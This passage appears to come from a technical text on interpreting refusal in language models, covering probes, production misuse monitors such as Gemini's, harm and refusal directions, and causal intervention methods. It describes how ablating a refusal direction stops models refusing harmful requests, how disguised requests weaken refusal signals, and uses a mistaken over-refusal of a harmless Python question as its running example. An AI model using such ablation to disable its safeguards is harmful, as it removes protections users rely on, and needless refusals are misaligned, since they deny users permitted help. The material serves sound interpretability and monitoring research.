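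The account is plausible, but Ifebi and colleagues chose the level, and it may not be the point at which the models start to refuse. The relation between harm and refusal also varied between models. In two models, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68), but in the third they tended to have a stronger one (0.53).

Using a separate probe for each language has another limitation, because a Turkish probe may use different information from an English one. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) partly addresses this by using a single direction from languages with plenty of training text. Removing the direction reduced refusals in those languages. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in several lower-resource languages where the model seldom refused, though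 the scores were smaller, as in the invented Turkish case.

Probes did much worse on mixed-language requests. Li and colleagues tested them on requests that switch between English and another language, using labels from Llama Guard. Even after they retrained the probes on ten languages, AUROC ranged from 0.355 to 0.557. A probe may therefore miss harm in a mixed-language request that it can detect when the request is fully translated.

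*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages, the direction that separates refused from answered requests was almost at right angles to the direction for harm at every layer. This fits the idea that the model represents harm and refusal separately, but the angle alone does not prove it, because two directions at right angles can separate the same two groups, as in the example with the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The multilingual behaviour is stronger evidence, because the models answer requests that a probe can still identify as harmful.

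### Whose verdict is being explained

When a company uses a probe to issue the verdict, and not just to study a chat model, the probe's weights become part of the explanation.

Suppose a service runs a linear probe on every request, and the probe blocks the Python question. The probe's weights and constant are a completely faithful explanation of how it got from the hidden state to the label. They do not explain how the model's layers turned the words into that hidden state, or why the chat model would refuse the question, since it may never have generated a response.

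The user may see the same apology whether the probe or the chat model blocked the question. If the probe blocked it, retraining the chat model to answer would not help unless the retraining also moved the hidden state across the probe's boundary. An engineer therefore has to find out which component blocked the question before choosing a repair.

A linear probe on a model of this kind has thousands of weights. Listing them would be a faithful explanation, but it would be useless to the person whose request the service blocked, because each weight applies to a single number in a hidden state, and that number usually has no obvious meaning.

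Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that the company has deployed in public versions of Gemini. The design they selected for most of their experiments works as follows:

1. It takes the hidden state of every token at a layer halfway through the model.
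2. A small network with two layers of 100 units transforms each state.
3. Ten attention heads compute weighted averages over windows of ten tokens.
4. The highest result becomes the score. Above a cut-off, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue.

An engineer with the weights and hidden states can reproduce every label exactly. But the network in step 2 is nonlinear, so the effect of one number in a hidden state depends on the others, and no fixed list of weights summarises the decision. The engineer could look up which windows had the highest scores, but this would not identify the words responsible, because the hidden states in a window also carry information from earlier tokens.

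Some verdicts do not come from the probe at all. Kramár and colleagues also tested a combined system with two cut-offs:

- score at or below the lower cut-off: harmless
- score between the cut-offs: a language model decides
- score at or above the upper cut-off: harmful

Combining the probe with the language model produced fewer errors than using either alone, while sending only about 8% of requests to the language model. For those requests, the probe's weights explain why the system sent them on, but not how the language model classified them. Anthropic's screening of Claude Fable 5.1, in which a probe passes suspicious traffic to a separate model, raises the same issue.

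Kramár and colleagues chose their probe for its error rates and cost. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and 6.71% of harmless questions about security, and it missed 8.58% of short attack requests. When attacks were placed in very long prompts, it missed 3.03% of them, while a simple linear probe missed 99.13%. This is a strong reason to give up the linear probe, even though it is more readable. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) goes further and replaces the usual linear readout with a small recurrent network, which carries information from token to token. This improved accuracy but makes the score at any one token harder to trace.

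None of these measurements concerns Gemini's own refusals. The probes could work perfectly as filters even if Gemini did not use the information they detect.

### A detector with audit records

Some developers advertise detectors that people can inspect. For example, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, which is meant to provide "machine-readable audit records" of when and how harmfulness emerges in a model.

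HERALD fits a harm direction at every layer and measures how closely the last token's hidden state aligns with it. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 32 values. HERALD reduces them to seven features, including the final value, the total rise, the share of steps at which the value increases, and the onset layer, where the value first passes a threshold. A network with 288 parameters turns the features into a label.

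A record for the Python question might show that the harm score passed the threshold at layer 9, rose at 80% of the steps and ended at 0.45. An auditor could change one feature, rerun the small network and see whether the label changes. This makes HERALD much easier to inspect than the Gemini probes, and the record is faithful to the last step of the detector's computation.

The claim that the record shows harmfulness emerging is much less secure. Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harm directions with random ones as a control:

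| Directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to harm labels (average F1) | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Random (average F1) | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The direction matters, as they conclude from the difference of about nine points, but the random directions still perform surprisingly well. A detector built on random directions would produce records with the same seven features, and an auditor would find those records just as convincing. Yet an entry such as "harm appears at layer 9" would be false, because the direction would have nothing to do with harm.

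The shape of the rise also contributes little to the detector's verdict. Using only the final value, the detector scored 84.7 on Llama, 1.6 points below the full version. An auditor who reads a detailed layer-by-layer history of the prompt may therefore give it more weight than that difference justifies.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the harm direction affects refusals. They used 200 disguised harmful requests that the models normally refuse, and removed the direction at the layer where the harm score rose fastest. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0% on Llama and from 93.0% to 58.5% on OLMo2. Removing the direction at an early or late layer had a much smaller effect. The direction at that fastest-rising layer therefore seems to contribute to refusal, which is more than most studies of separability establish. But the models still refused about 60% of the requests, so an explanation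 based on this direction alone would leave out much of what produces refusals. Removing a random direction at the same layer would have shown how much of the fall came simply from disturbing the model.

### What a monitor needs and what an explanation needs

The important questions about a monitor are how often it is wrong, how soon it raises an alarm and how much it costs. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with guard models on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B. The best probe detected unsafe responses with an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.996 for the guard model Qwen3Guard. With cut-offs meant to flag 5% of safe responses, that probe flagged 19.0% and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%.

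The probes needed far less additional computation than Qwen3Guard because they reuse hidden states that the chat model has already computed. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much as a probe that averages over a moving window. When Guan and colleagues ran the monitors during generation, this windowed probe flagged only 1.7% of safe responses, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3Guard, but it caught slightly fewer unsafe ones. A company could reasonably choose either monitor without knowing why the chat model writes unsafe responses.

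A monitor can rely on a by-product of the model's processing that has no effect on the response, as long as the by-product and the response keep occurring together. But an explanation of the response has to include something that helped produce it.

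## Changing internal states to test necessity and sufficiency

Researchers test whether a hidden state helps produce a refusal by changing the state during a run and observing the effect on the response. These experiments, called interventions, can support causal claims that probe scores cannot. One weakness is that a model with an altered state may behave in ways that the unaltered model never does.

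### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues classify claims about models with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Higher rungs need stronger evidence, and evidence from one rung does not settle questions on the next. For refusal, the rungs look like this:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
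|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain hidden states go with refusals? | A probe can predict refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the hidden states change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusals under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new kinds of prompt |
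| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims allowed a reading stronger than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. For example, researchers may show only that a probe predicts refusal, but write that a layer "encodes" refusal. Many readers will take this to mean that the layer helps cause refusals.

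### Observing a value and setting it

Pearl's notation separates the first two rungs. Let h be the hidden state at some layer and y the event that the model refuses. The expression do(h := h̃) means that a researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The two probabilities to compare are:

- p(y | h) = the chance of a refusal in runs where the hidden state happens to be h
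- p(y | do(h := h̃)) = the chance of a refusal when the researcher sets the hidden state to h̃

A hidden state's correlation with refusal can differ from its effect on refusal if something earlier in the model affects both. Suppose half of a set of requests mention violence. An early layer detects this and sets two numbers in a later hidden state, a and b, to 1 for those requests and 0 for the rest. The layers after that don't use a, and they produce a refusal 90% of the time when b is 1 and 10% when b is 0.

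| Requests | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| All requests, nothing changed | 50% |
| Only requests where a is already 1 | 90% |
| All requests, with a set to 1 | 50% |
| All requests, with b set to 1 | 90% |

A probe on a predicts refusals exactly as well as a probe on b, because the early layer controls both numbers. Setting the numbers is the only way to tell that b affects refusals and a does not.

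### One direction that controls refusal

Most interventions on refusal move hidden states along a single direction. A necessity test removes the part of each state that lies along the direction and checks whether the model stops refusing. A sufficiency test increases that part and checks whether the model starts refusing requests it would normally answer. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the direction lies along the first coordinate, removing that part gives (0, 4), and adding 2 to it gives (5, 4).

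The best-known result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that affected refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

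To choose each direction, Arditi and colleagues compared many candidates and kept the one that changed refusals most reliably while disturbing other behaviour least. They did not look for the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, so their result does not show that a probe with a high AUROC has found something that controls refusal.

The best direction for detecting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). For deception and high stakes, directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, were better for detection, while directions computed by subtracting one class average from the other were better for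 changing the output. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. The best layer for changing the output was also sometimes well before the best layer for detection.

The experiments also do not fully support the words "necessary and sufficient", because they measured average refusal rates on particular sets of prompts. Joshi and colleagues point out that calling a component necessary means that the output for a specific input would have been different without it. They add that a component can pass a sufficiency test even if other components could produce the same behaviour. The findings of Arditi and colleagues are much stronger evidence than a separability score, but they do not show that every refusal depends on this direction.

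The direction's meaning is uncertain too. In one example, Gemma 7B was asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health. With the direction added, it refused and wrote that yoga could be dangerous because some poses strain the body. The intervention may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, in which case the written reason was partly accurate. Or it may have triggered a refusal, and the model then wrote a reason to fit. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of its effect, and say that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

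### Harm and refusal at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two possibilities. They examined Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which is one of the marker tokens that follow the request.

They chose these places because they had earlier found that the models refused far fewer of the same harmful requests without the closing markers. Some refusals therefore seem to form while the models process the markers.

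Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so these cases cannot show whether a group of hidden states reflects harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues used the hidden states from these two kinds of cases as reference groups, then measured which group was closer to the hidden states from the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

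| Exception | At the end of the request | At the end of the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to harmful requests it refused | Closer to harmless requests it answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to harmless requests it answered | Closer to harmful requests it refused |

The states grouped by harm at the end of the request, but at the end of the whole input they grouped by what the model went on to do. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of exception grouped by harm in all the models only at the request's last token.

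If this pattern holds for the question about killing a Python process, then when a model wrongly refuses it, the model's internal state would be in the harmless group at the question mark and in the refused group a few tokens later. The explanation "The request fell in the harmful group" would then be false at the question mark but could look true at the later token.

These groupings are still only associations. In a forum post also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers themselves raise a counterargument. The states at the end of the input might group by how harmful the model perceives a request to be, and the model might have misjudged the exceptions. It would then have refused a harmless request because it thought the request was harmful.

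Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the model's internal states at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the full input. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse them, so refusal rates alone could not show whether the added direction had changed the model's judgement or pushed it directly towards refusing.

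### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the usual link between harm and refusal words is reversed. The template begins "User wants to" and continues with the request, such as "make a cake". It then asks: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". A model that considers a request harmful should now give a word of agreement instead of a word of refusal. The slides for the paper, by Zhao and colleagues, give these examples:

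| Request | Usual answer | Intervention | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The most persuasive result in the experiment is that, for harmless requests, only the harmfulness direction changes the answer. Adding that direction in an ordinary conversation leads to replies such as "Sorry", but in this experiment it leads to "Certainly". A change in the model's representation of how harmful the request is would easily explain both effects, while a simple preference for refusal words could not.

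The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues infer that it leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because the answer about the cake stays "No". But adding it also changes the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", and it is hard to see why a refusal direction would make bombs seem harmless. More likely, the direction makes words like "No" more probable whatever the question. If so, the model might have answered "No" about the cake even if the intervention had made the cake seem harmful. Answer words unrelated to refusal, such as "A" and "B", would make a change in judgement easier to detect.

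In most of the experiments, a refusal meant a reply with a standard phrase such as "Sorry", but in this task the researchers counted "No" as a refusal. A reader of the post objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. If the reader is right, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal here, which weakens the claim that it controls refusal.

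The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. The direction makes the model produce whichever words express refusal in the context. They accepted that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt did not require one of the two words. The researchers expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still give an answer similar to "No".

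This reply narrows the claim considerably. If the direction mainly promotes refusal words, then citing a high value along it to explain a refusal is close to saying that the model refused because it was about to write "Sorry". That can be true, but it would not help a user who wants to know what was wrong with the request. The user would learn more from an explanation based on the harmfulness direction, provided that this direction also contributed to that refusal.

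Other results from Zhao and colleagues support the distinction. Some disguised harmful requests lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Retraining models to accept harmful requests also did little to change how their internal states grouped by harm. Llorente-Saguer similarly found that harmful and harmless prompts stay separable in models modified to stop refusing.

Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier, Latent Guard, from the groups at the end of the request. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. This result concerns prediction and adds no causal evidence.

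Later researchers have adopted the distinction. *HARC* (2026) computes both directions at the same two tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Hidden states that never occur

An added vector can push a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Suppose harmless requests score about 1 along a refusal direction and harmful ones about 5. Adding 4 to a harmless request's score puts it in the normal range for harmful requests. Adding 12 raises it to 13, far above what real prompts produce. If the model refuses the harmless request only at 13, the experiment is little help in explaining why it refuses requests that score 5.

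Even a modest change to a hidden state can combine individually normal features in an unusual way. For example, hidden states for questions about yoga normally have low refusal scores. If a researcher raises the score to that of a bomb request but keeps everything the model represents about yoga, the resulting state may be one that never occurs otherwise.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that interventions can exaggerate a direction's importance. They studied activation patching, which copies all or part of a hidden state. Copying the whole state just before the output has exactly the same effect on the next word as replacing the entire input, so it measures how large an effect the model itself produces.

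Researchers compared copying a model's whole internal state with copying only the part along a direction learned by distributed alignment search. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to choose between "terrible" and "great" as the next word of a film review. Copying only that part moved the output three times as far as copying the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

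A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the remainder of the state pushes in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole:

- effect of the whole state = effect along the direction + effect of everything else

Suppose a researcher copies the whole hidden state from "How do I kill a person?" into a run on the Python question, and this raises the log odds of refusal by 2. (Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusal to the chance of no refusal.) If copying only a learned direction raises them by 6, the rest of the state must lower them by about 4. Reporting only the 6 would greatly overstate how differently the model normally treats the two requests.

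Much of the excess came from the training objective, which favored directions with the largest possible effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, learned directions sometimes had an effect even at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did not learn their published refusal directions this way, so these results don't show that the effects of those directions are exaggerated. But a strong effect on its own is a poor measure of how much the model relies on a direction, especially if the researchers selected the direction for its effect.

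### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also work through a part of the model that is inactive in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal numbers:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output. The number h₁ is disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The number h₂ is dormant because it is always zero, though a nonzero value would affect the output.

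For an input of 1, the internal state is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but copies in the state's value along one direction from the run on 5, and that this direction combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The copied difference comes entirely from h₁, but the direction spreads it over h₁ and h₂. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the same output as for an input of 5, although the intervention did not change h₃.

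Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers tried to change its choice by copying information about the order of the names from another sentence. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

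| What they copied | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| All the internal values of one MLP block | −8% |
| A learned direction in that block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% |
| A learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Copying everything in the MLP block did not reduce the preference, but copying one direction in it cut the preference almost in half. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect, and the researchers argue that interventions on hidden states are less prone to this problem. That is reassuring for work on refusal, which mostly uses hidden states.

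Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test also rejects genuine explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the input. But some combinations of h₂ and h₃ cancel out in the output, so the direction for h₃ has a disconnected part too. Without that part, copying the value from the run on 5 changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would label h₃ an illusion. They regard such effects as facts about a network's geometry that interpretability methods should be able to find. They also note that the intervention on the MLP block changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant.

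Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that the distinction between the three numbers in the tiny network is artificial, because another choice of axes would reverse the roles. They also defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one output, so a part can matter without changing the preferred name by itself.

Wu and colleagues are right that the decomposition is an unreliable test. But the comparison with the whole MLP block does not depend on the decomposition, and it is the better evidence that the block contributes little in normal runs. Two active parts of the block could instead be cancelling each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that such directions exist in many MLP layers.

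Dormant pathways are a particular risk in sufficiency tests of refusal. Suppose a number in the hidden state is zero for every real request but would trigger a refusal if it were 5. A researcher who set it to 5 would make the model refuse everything, and might conclude that this number normally causes refusals. A necessity test would reveal the mistake, since removing a value that is always zero changes nothing. Passing both tests is therefore much stronger evidence than passing only one. Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions passed both, so a purely dormant pathway cannot explain their results.

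### Removing one concept can damage another

Necessity tests are open to a different error. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a general necessity test for language models such as BERT, which removes a property from the hidden states and measures how the model's behaviour changes. For example, the test can remove part-of-speech information from the hidden state of the word "ran" and check whether the model's word prediction changes. If it does, the model presumably used that information.

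*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this inference assumes the removal erases only the chosen property. Concepts that tend to occur together often have overlapping directions, in which case removing one also weakens the other.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The direction for harm is (1, 0), and the direction for violent subject matter is (0.6, 0.8). A request with the state (3, 4) has a violence score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Removing the harm direction leaves (0, 4), and the violence score falls to 3.2. If the model refuses requests with a violence score above 4 and never uses the harm score, it will stop refusing this request. A researcher will wrongly conclude that the harm direction was necessary.

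A removal can also be incomplete. After Llorente-Saguer removed one harm direction from saved states, a different method of reading those states could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. If refusals continue after a removal, the model may be using the information that remains, or it may have a backup. Makelov and colleagues cite research in which normally inactive components took over when another component was removed, a problem similar to the comment with two insults. A negative result in a necessity test therefore does not prove that the model ignores the concept.

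### Controls for an intervention

The simplest control is to repeat the intervention with a random direction. For a sufficiency test, the researcher adds a random vector of the same length as the original. If the model then refuses harmless requests or gives garbled replies just as often, the original direction has no special role.

Removing a random direction is a weak control for a necessity test. Hidden states usually have only a small component along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, so removing it changes them very little. A better control is to remove a direction along which prompts vary about as much as they do along the harm direction, but for an unrelated reason, such as whether they are questions or instructions. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, but only 30 after the harm direction is removed, and 60 after the unrelated direction is removed instead. A general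 disturbance could then account for 35 of the 65 lost refusals. Removing a random direction would probably have left refusals near 95, which would have made all 65 lost refusals look specific to harm.

Researchers also need to match the size of the interventions when they compare directions. Otherwise, one direction might seem more powerful just because its vector is longer. Bajwa and Poesio scaled every direction so that one unit moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. They then tested seven settings between −2 and +2 units.

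The result of an intervention test also depends on which outcome is measured. Bajwa and Poesio measured whether an intervention changed the model's perception of a situation and whether it changed the model's behaviour, and the two measures sometimes gave opposite results. Zhao and colleagues drew the same distinction between judging a request harmful and refusing it. Li and colleagues found in their audit that different ways of intervening can also give conflicting results. A model that writes nonsense also stops using refusal phrases, so Arditi and colleagues counted refusals separately from responses that a guard model labelled unsafe.

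A last control is to test abilities that should be unrelated to refusal. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, most models scored about the same as before on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 90.8% on a mathematics test, down from 91.2%. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which chat models often refuse to discuss. The lower scores might therefore reflect the loss of refusal rather than damage to an unrelated ability.

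## Counterfactual evidence about a single verdict

When a model refuses to answer a question about killing a Python process, the user wants to know why it refused that particular question. Average refusal rates can't show this, because a direction that matters for most harmful requests may have had no effect on this refusal. A counterfactual explanation describes a change and the verdict the model would have given with it, such as "The model would have answered if you had written 'stop' instead of 'kill'." Researchers can test this claim by making the change, in the prompt or inside the model, and running the model again.

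### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differ in one respect, usually a single word. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) pair a request for instructions on making a bomb from everyday items with the same sentence, made harmless by replacing "bomb" with "model".

Pairs of this kind can also test explanations of a mistaken refusal. Suppose a model refuses the Python question. One engineer thinks it reacts to "kill" whatever comes next, and another thinks it takes "Python" for a snake. Their explanations predict these replies to three variants:

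| Variant | If "kill" alone caused the refusal | If the model took Python for a snake |
|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a Python process? | Answer | Answer |
| How do I kill a Linux process? | Refusal | Answer |
| How do I kill a python? | Refusal | Refusal |

Only the Linux question can distinguish between the two explanations. An answer to a variant that replaces "kill" with "stop" would fit both equally well.

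Chat models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a single changed reply may be due to chance. If a model refuses the original prompt 60% of the time and the variant 50% of the time, one refusal followed by one answer is weak evidence that the edit mattered. Testers should therefore compare the probabilities of refusal for the two prompts.

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run this test. However, it does not show the steps between the word and the refusal, which an explanation based on hidden states is meant to describe.

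### Copying a state from the harmless twin

An interchange intervention makes the change inside the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it with a base input, which the model processes, and a source input, which supplies some of the internal values. For a refusal, the steps are:

1. Run the harmless twin and save one hidden state, such as the one at the last token after layer 15.
2. Run the refused prompt as far as the same token and layer.
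3. Replace its hidden state with the saved one and let the model finish.
4. Compare the verdict with the one that the explanation predicts.

Yeo and colleagues used the same operation, activation patching, on written reasons. It becomes a test of an explanation when the researcher states in advance what effect the copying should have. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) treats the explanation as a small program, makes corresponding changes in the program and the network, and counts a success when their outputs match. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses the share of successes as a score, called interchange intervention accuracy.

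The choice of pairs affects this score. If 80 of 100 copies should leave the verdict unchanged, an explanation that points to a state the model never uses would still be right about those 80. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* avoids this by focusing on pairs where the copy should change the output.

A state copied whole is one the model produced for a real prompt, unlike a state moved along a direction. Copying also doesn't require the researcher to choose the size of the change.

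Copying the last token's whole state from the twin into the refused prompt carries over every difference between the prompts that the state encodes. In a chat model, the last token is the same marker in both prompts, so copying its state before the first layer changes nothing. Copying it after the last layer always gives the refused prompt the twin's next-word probabilities. Copying it between layers shows how early the difference between the prompts has reached the last token, but not whether that difference is harm, vocabulary or subject matter.

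To isolate harm, a researcher would have to copy only part of the state, and the result would mix two runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a mixture can fall outside the range of natural states. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. This doesn't matter if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a dormant pathway.

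*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) guards against this by checking that the altered states resemble natural ones, and their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99. Changes of similar size at the next token had a very different effect, which is good evidence that general disruption did not cause the result.

An intervention's resulting state may resemble natural ones, but this is weak evidence that the intervention is reliable. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, then ran 1.4 million interventions to look for ones that gave the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural states detected these misleading interventions with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing,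 because the misleading interventions tended to produce states closer to natural ones.

Liu and Chen's own test restricts neurons in later layers to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of values was unusual, AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, so the problem may be rare in practice. None of these tests involved refusals.

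### Total and indirect effects

If a copied state changes the verdict, researchers can then trace how the change travelled through the rest of the model. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied a method for this from causal inference, the study of how to establish causes and effects from data. In their example, a drug affects patients directly but may also cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin has an effect of its own, so it is a mediator of the drug's effect.

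Their treatment was a change of word. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The mediator could be any part of the model, such as a neuron. They defined three effects:

- total effect: the change in the output when "man" replaces "nurse"
- direct effect: the change when "man" replaces "nurse" but the neuron keeps its value from the "nurse" run
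- indirect effect: the change when "nurse" stays but the neuron takes its value from the "man" run

A researcher can measure these effects for a single case by running the model on the same sentence under every condition, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

The same method works for refusals, given a score that rises as refusal becomes more likely. Suppose the Python question scores −1.0. A researcher reruns it, replacing the output of an early attention block with that block's output from the run on "How do I kill a person?", and the score rises to 1.0, a total effect of 2.0. The researcher then repeats the replacement but resets a later MLP block to its original output for the Python question. The score now rises only to −0.5, an effect of 0.5. The other 1.5, or 75% of the total, passed through the MLP block.

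That percentage comes from subtracting the direct effect from the total, and it can differ from the indirect effect as defined above. Suppose the score rises by 2.0 only if both blocks change. Resetting the MLP block then removes the whole effect, so the subtraction gives a share of 100%. But changing the MLP block alone does nothing, so its indirect effect is zero. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. They considered this surprising in a nonlinear model, and the same may not be true for refusals.

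### Detecting harm and producing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* to examine how a model gets from recognising harm to refusing. They studied 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each a base model and the chat model trained from it.

Since every block adds its output to a running sum, they could examine each contribution separately. They trained probes on the blocks' outputs to find where harm is easiest to detect. They also converted hidden states at every layer into word scores, as if the model ended there, and compared eight words typical of refusals with eight typical of helpful answers:

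- refusal score = log(sum of e^score over the refusal words) − log(sum of e^score over the helpful words)

A block's refusal writing is the change in this score when the model adds the block's output. To exclude blocks that promote refusal words for every prompt, Weng and colleagues subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. If a block raises the score by an average of 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.4 on harmless ones, the difference is 1.1.

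Harm was easier to detect in the outputs of attention blocks than in those of MLP blocks in all 36 models, especially in early layers. It was already detectable in the base models, and chat training did not systematically make it easier to detect. However, refusal writing increased in all 18 pairs for MLP blocks, but in only 12 for attention blocks. Chat training therefore seems mainly to link refusal to information the model already has. This would explain why Llorente-Saguer found harmful and harmless prompts as separable in base models as in chat models.

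Chat training also seemed to move the MLP blocks' refusal writing towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the positive writing in base models and 64% in chat models. But only the chat models had read the prompts in a chat format. When Weng and colleagues gave the base and chat models in six pairs identical text, the chat model still had more refusal writing in all six, but the last quarter's share was higher in only two. The increase in refusal writing is therefore well supported, but where it occurs depends partly on the prompt format.

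In six models that can reason before answering, harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning. MLP blocks wrote refusal only weakly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but strongly at the start of the answer (median 16.76). They also wrote it strongly at the start of the answer when reasoning was switched off (13.94).

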